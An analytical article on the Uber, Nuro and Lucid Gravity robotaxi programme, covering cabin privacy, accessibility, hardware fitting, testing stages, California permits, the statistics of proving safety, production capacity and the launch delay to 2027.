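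Software could help many other disabled riders at little cost. Waymo offers three levels of spoken detail during the ride, shows spoken trip updates as text for deaf passengers and lets customers ask for a pickup on their own side of the street. Uber has not said which of these aids, if any, it will provide in the Gravity. A large touchscreen makes spoken feedback more important, because a blind rider cannot find the support button by feel. Uber allows service animals in autonomous cars but asks riders to leave pets at home.

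### Cabin cameras and privacy

Several of these jobs are much easier with cameras inside the car. Uber's guide says its partners use cabin cameras to check that autonomous cars are clean, find lost items, help in emergencies and make sure riders follow the rules. Staff look at the footage only "on an as-needed basis", and microphones switch on when a rider calls support. Waymo gives similar reasons but adds a much broader one, improving its products and services.

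The partners have not published how many cameras the Gravity's cabin has, which seats they cover or how long anyone keeps the recordings. Access is harder to judge because each company involved could have a reason to see inside. Uber designed the cabin experience, Nuro's remote staff assist the car, and an outside fleet company may clean it. The phrase "as needed" does not specify who decides.

How much the car needs to record depends on the purpose. The system could find a forgotten bag or a spill without filming passengers, by comparing a still picture taken before the ride with one taken after everybody has left. An emergency requires a live view, but that could begin when a rider asks for help or the car detects a crash. Continuous recording would help Uber settle disputes about damage or an assault, but it would also mean filming thousands of uneventful family journeys.

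A support call also affects the other riders. If Maya's husband presses the button to ask about the route, the microphone may pick up the teenagers talking in the third row, who may have no screen showing that the microphone is on. A light or a spoken notice in every row would let all six riders know when someone outside the car could hear them.

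## Building the robotaxi and testing it on the road

For the engineering prototypes, Lucid delivered Gravitys to Nuro, which fitted them with its sensors and computers. For the commercial fleet, Lucid plans to install the hardware while it builds each car in Casa Grande. Lucid (2025) calls this version a "special variant" of the Gravity. Nuro's software is installed later, when Uber commissions the car.

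### Fitting the hardware after delivery or on the assembly line

Fitting equipment to a finished car takes a lot of labour but little preparation. A factory has to design tools, set up new workstations and train people before it equips its first car. If that preparation costs F, and each car costs r to retrofit or a to equip on the line, the line becomes cheaper after

N = F / (r − a)

cars. With invented figures of $20 million for preparation, $6,000 for a retrofit and $1,200 for the same work on the line, N is about 4,200. For the first hundred prototypes, the line would have saved less than half a million dollars, so retrofitting them made sense. For a fleet of 10,000, it would save $48 million.

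Wiring is also simpler on the assembly line, because workers can lay the cables before the roof lining and trim go in, and engineers can plan one set of cables for the whole car. A technician who retrofits a Gravity has to remove the trim, thread new cables past the old ones and put everything back. The halo's cables must also enter the body, and every hole made by hand may let water in.

If one end of a 20 cm sensor bracket sits 1 mm too far forward, the sensor points about 0.3 degrees off, which is half a metre at 100 metres. Calibration can correct this, but hand-fitted brackets produce a different error in each car. Factory jigs, which hold parts in position during assembly, keep the errors small, and one station with fixed targets can measure every car the same way.

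The split between Lucid's hardware and Nuro's software complicates sensor calibration. Lucid can check at the factory that each sensor responds, but if Uber commissions the car in the Bay Area, the car will have travelled roughly 700 miles before it receives the software that uses those sensors. Calibrating them again on arrival would be sensible. The partners have not said who will do this or where.

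Factory-built cars should be easier to repair than the prototypes, because every car has the same parts in the same places and mechanics can follow one manual. Nuro's technicians know the prototypes well, but a depot that maintains hundreds of taxis cannot depend on the people who built them.

Nuro can try a new radar bracket on one prototype and discard it the next day, but a bad bracket on the assembly line ends up in every car until somebody notices. *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) mentions a recall that halted shipments of the consumer Gravity for nearly a month. A comparable fault could take a whole robotaxi fleet off the road, which is a good reason to start with a small batch.

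### From the first prototypes to employee rides

By July 2025, one prototype was driving itself on a closed circuit in Las Vegas, according to Lucid, Nuro, and Uber. Lucid delivered the first cars of the engineering fleet in September. In late October, people were still driving them manually on public roads, a Nuro spokesperson said in Bloomberg Law's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025).

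Manual driving is a useful way to test the added hardware, including whether the halo whistles or leaks and whether the sensors stay aligned over potholes. A person steers and brakes on these drives, so they don't test how well the computers do so.

In December 2025, Nuro began letting the prototypes drive themselves on public roads in the Bay Area, with safety operators in the driver's seat. This tested the whole system, from the sensors through Nuro's computers to Lucid's steering and brakes. According to the companies' June 2026 press release, *Uber, Nuro, and Lucid to Bring Robotaxi Service to Houston in 2027*, Nuro was then operating nearly 100 engineering vehicles around the clock in California and Texas. Long hours expose the equipment to heat, vibration and darkness, and can reveal faults that a short test would miss.

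But a safety operator also makes it harder to learn how the car would behave on its own. If the operator brakes when a cyclist wobbles, the drive doesn't show whether the car would have braked a moment later. Engineers can replay the recording in a simulator without the operator's action, but they then have to guess how the cyclist would have reacted. The operator can also take over if a computer fails, so supervised driving is weak evidence that the backup systems work.

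Engineers can test the backups by deliberately causing faults. Lucid lists four kinds of test: hardware-in-the-loop simulation, closed-course driving, extreme-temperature cycles and driving scenarios with the self-driving system connected. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real part, such as a brake controller, to a computer that simulates the rest of the car. They can then repeatedly cut the part's power during a simulated emergency stop without endangering anyone. Nobody can list every unusual thing that might happen on a road, so Lucid's claim that "every edge case is stress-tested" cannot be literally true. Lucid has published no results from these tests.

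In April 2026, selected Uber employees began hailing the prototypes through the app, with a safety operator still on board. These rides could reveal problems such as a confusing screen, a door that is hard to find in the dark or a car that stops too far from the kerb. They could also test the six-rider layout fairly, because the operator sits in the one seat that riders cannot use. However, they could not show how members of the public would manage on their own, because Uber's employees probably know the app better and the operator could explain a delay or shut a door.

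California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Nuro permission that spring to test the Gravity without a safety operator. Nuro dates the permit to April, while Faisal gives May. It covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day or night, at up to 45 mph, according to Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*. That area does not include San Francisco, which is a separate county. Nuro said at the time that it was not ready to start, according to AllMind, a site that summarises financial news, and it began driverless testing six or seven months later.

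### Driverless tests in four cities

Nuro tested the Gravity without a driver on its closed course in Las Vegas before removing the operators from public roads. Faisal reports that the tests included encounters with pedestrians and right-of-way violations. Engineers can repeat the same near miss on a closed course and change its timing by half a second each time, but they can only stage events they have thought of.

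The tests the partners announced on 24 November take place in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, which are neighbouring suburbs in Santa Clara County. Nuro is based in Mountain View, so its staff should be able to reach a stranded car quickly. The partners plan to add more Bay Area cities in 2027. GeekRadar noted that the cars in Houston still have safety operators.

These are the first tests on public roads in which the Gravity has to handle its own faults with nobody on board to take over, so they also test its backup systems and Nuro's remote staff and recovery crews. They provide little information about the cabin because employees have not yet taken driverless rides. They don't cover San Francisco's hills and crowds or freeway speeds, which the permit rules out.

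Kothari reports that the driverless tests include a fleet of more than 100 Gravitys, but that may be the size of the whole programme rather than the number of cars now driving without an operator. Faisal gives the same figure for all the Gravitys Lucid has delivered, and part of the fleet was in Texas in June. The fleet has also grown more slowly than some reports imply, since Nuro still counted "nearly 100" vehicles in May.

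### What has changed since CES

Kothari reports hardware and software upgrades in the driverless test cars but does not identify them, nor do Faisal and GeekRadar. The upgrades could be new sensors, a later version of the main computer or factory-made replacements for parts that Nuro had fitted by hand.

Factory-made parts would fit the plan in the June press release, under which Lucid was to build the first "production validation" robotaxis in Arizona within weeks and add them to the test fleet. Carmakers build such vehicles with the tools and methods they intend to use for manufacture, so they can test the factory as well as the car. The partners also wanted to use these robotaxis for safety testing and homologation (showing that a vehicle meets the legal requirements for road use).

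Some of the driverless cars may therefore have come off the Arizona line and match the design shown at CES, but the partners have not confirmed this. Engineering vehicles were still in use that autumn. Herger (2026), in *Lucid-Nuro-Uber Engineering Vehicles in Mountain View*, published footage of several on the road on 9 October. The cabin photograph released in November does not show whether the sensors or computers have changed.

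How useful the earlier tests remain depends on what was upgraded. A new screen layout would not change what engineers had learned about the brakes, whereas a new lidar with different blind spots would require them to repeat part of the year's work. Nuro can run old recordings through new software, but it cannot recover data from a sensor that was not on the car.

### The missing safety results

The partners have not published the Gravity robotaxi's distance driven, number of interventions, collision record or any safety findings. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), a summary of news coverage, reports that the driverless phase began without a published trip count or distance. Results from Nuro's older delivery vehicles cannot substitute for this data, because those vehicles had a different body and carried no occupants.

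A count of interventions would be useful only with a definition of what was counted. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving system stops driving because it has detected a problem or the operator has taken over. One company might count every disengagement, while another might count only those in which a simulation later predicts a crash. For identical driving, the first might report 50 disengagements and the second only 2.

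Even a fleet with no serious crashes would have to drive for a long time to show that such crashes are rare. If a fleet drives M miles without a certain kind of event, the true rate is below about 3/M with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. A fleet of 100 robotaxis, each driving 180 miles a day, would need 167 days without a serious crash to show that such crashes happen less than once per million miles. Deaths on American roads occur a little more than once per 100 million miles. The same fleet would need about 46 years without a death to show that its rate was below one per 100 million miles.

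Road tests on this scale can find common faults but cannot show that the robotaxi kills fewer people than human drivers do. The safety case must rest partly on simulation and staged tests, so outsiders will need those results as well as the mileage to judge it.

### Production and the size of the order

Uber will carry the public in different cars from the prototypes in the test fleet, according to Briefly's *Uber to take on Waymo in San Francisco with Lucid, Nuro robotaxis*, so Lucid still has to build the launch fleet.

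Lucid had apparently not begun building that fleet by 24 November, since AiSeek reports that the company expected to start in the following weeks. In June, the summary of Manufacturing Business Technology's *Lucid, Uber, Nuro to Bring Robotaxi Service to Houston in 2027* described Lucid as already manufacturing robotaxis. Those were the production validation vehicles, and even they were still weeks away according to the press release. Lucid has not said how many it has since built.

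Uber's commitment has grown from 20,000 vehicles to at least 35,000 over six years. Electrek described all 35,000 as Gravitys, but the June press release also includes Lucid's future midsize vehicles. AllMind gives the split as 10,000 Gravitys and 25,000 midsize vehicles. By that split, fewer than a third of the 35,000 Lucids that Engadget reported are the car shown at CES. Uber has also raised its investment in Lucid from $300 million to $500 million, and Electrek puts Uber's stake at 11.5%.

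Building 10,000 Gravitys evenly over six years would mean making 32 a week. Lucid built 2,954 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, or about 227 a week, after cutting one of two assembly shifts in Arizona in June. The robotaxis would take up about 14% of that output. Lucid should therefore have enough factory capacity, but making the added equipment work reliably in every car will be harder.

### What must happen before paid driverless rides

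In California, the DMV regulates driverless cars, including their testing, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger services that use them.

| Permission | What it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DMV driverless testing permit | Tests without a safety operator | Granted in spring 2026 |
| CPUC drivered pilot permit | Unpaid passenger rides with a safety operator | Granted by May 2026 |
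| DMV deployment permit | Driverless operation beyond testing | Required; no application when Electrek reported the testing permit |
| CPUC driverless ride-hailing permit | Paid driverless rides for the public | Required; no application when Electrek reported the testing permit |

None of the coverage of the November announcement reports that Nuro has since applied for the last two.

Employees are due to be the first to ride without a safety operator, and Uber expects its first driverless passenger rides "in the coming months", according to Faisal. These rides will test the cabin properly, because no operator will be there to help. Nuro says its CPUC permit does not authorise driverless passenger operations, so it may need another permit for these rides, unless the commission treats the partners' employees differently from other passengers.

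Lucid must also complete its final validation with cars built on the production line. Even if a prototype passes a braking test, Lucid still has to show that the cars it builds in the factory can pass too.

Uber has to prepare its staff and depots before the public service begins. AiSeek reports that Nuro expects Uber to provide remote assistance and monitor the cars once the service starts, so people who may never have worked on the prototypes will need training. For Houston, where the partners plan to launch in mid-2027, Uber has secured a 50,000-square-foot depot for charging, cleaning and repairs. InsideEVs' *After San Francisco, The Lucid Gravity Robotaxi Eyes Its Next Big Market* reports four megawatts of power and 40 fast chargers at the site. If all 40 were in use, each could supply an average of 100 kW, a third of the Touring's maximum charging rate.

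### Why the launch moved to 2027

In July 2025, the partners planned to launch in a major American city in late 2026. When they announced the Houston service in June, they still expected to launch in the Bay Area in 2026, but in November they postponed the Bay Area launch to the first quarter of 2027. Kothari, Faisal and GeekRadar do not report the partners giving a reason for the delay.

Part of the explanation is that only five weeks of 2026 remained when the partners announced the driverless tests, too little time for employee rides, production and two more permits. This doesn't explain why the driverless tests began so long after the DMV allowed them. Nuro may have found problems, waited for the upgraded hardware or wanted more supervised driving first.

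Lucid laid off 18% of its staff in 2026 and also cut a shift. None of the partners has linked the delay to these cuts, which may not explain it because a first fleet needs few cars.

The new date leaves 18 weeks from the November announcement to the end of March. Nuro needed longer than that just to get from its testing permit to its first driverless road tests. A launch by then with a few dozen cars in the four suburbs looks possible if regulators move quickly, but a service across the whole Bay Area does not look possible.
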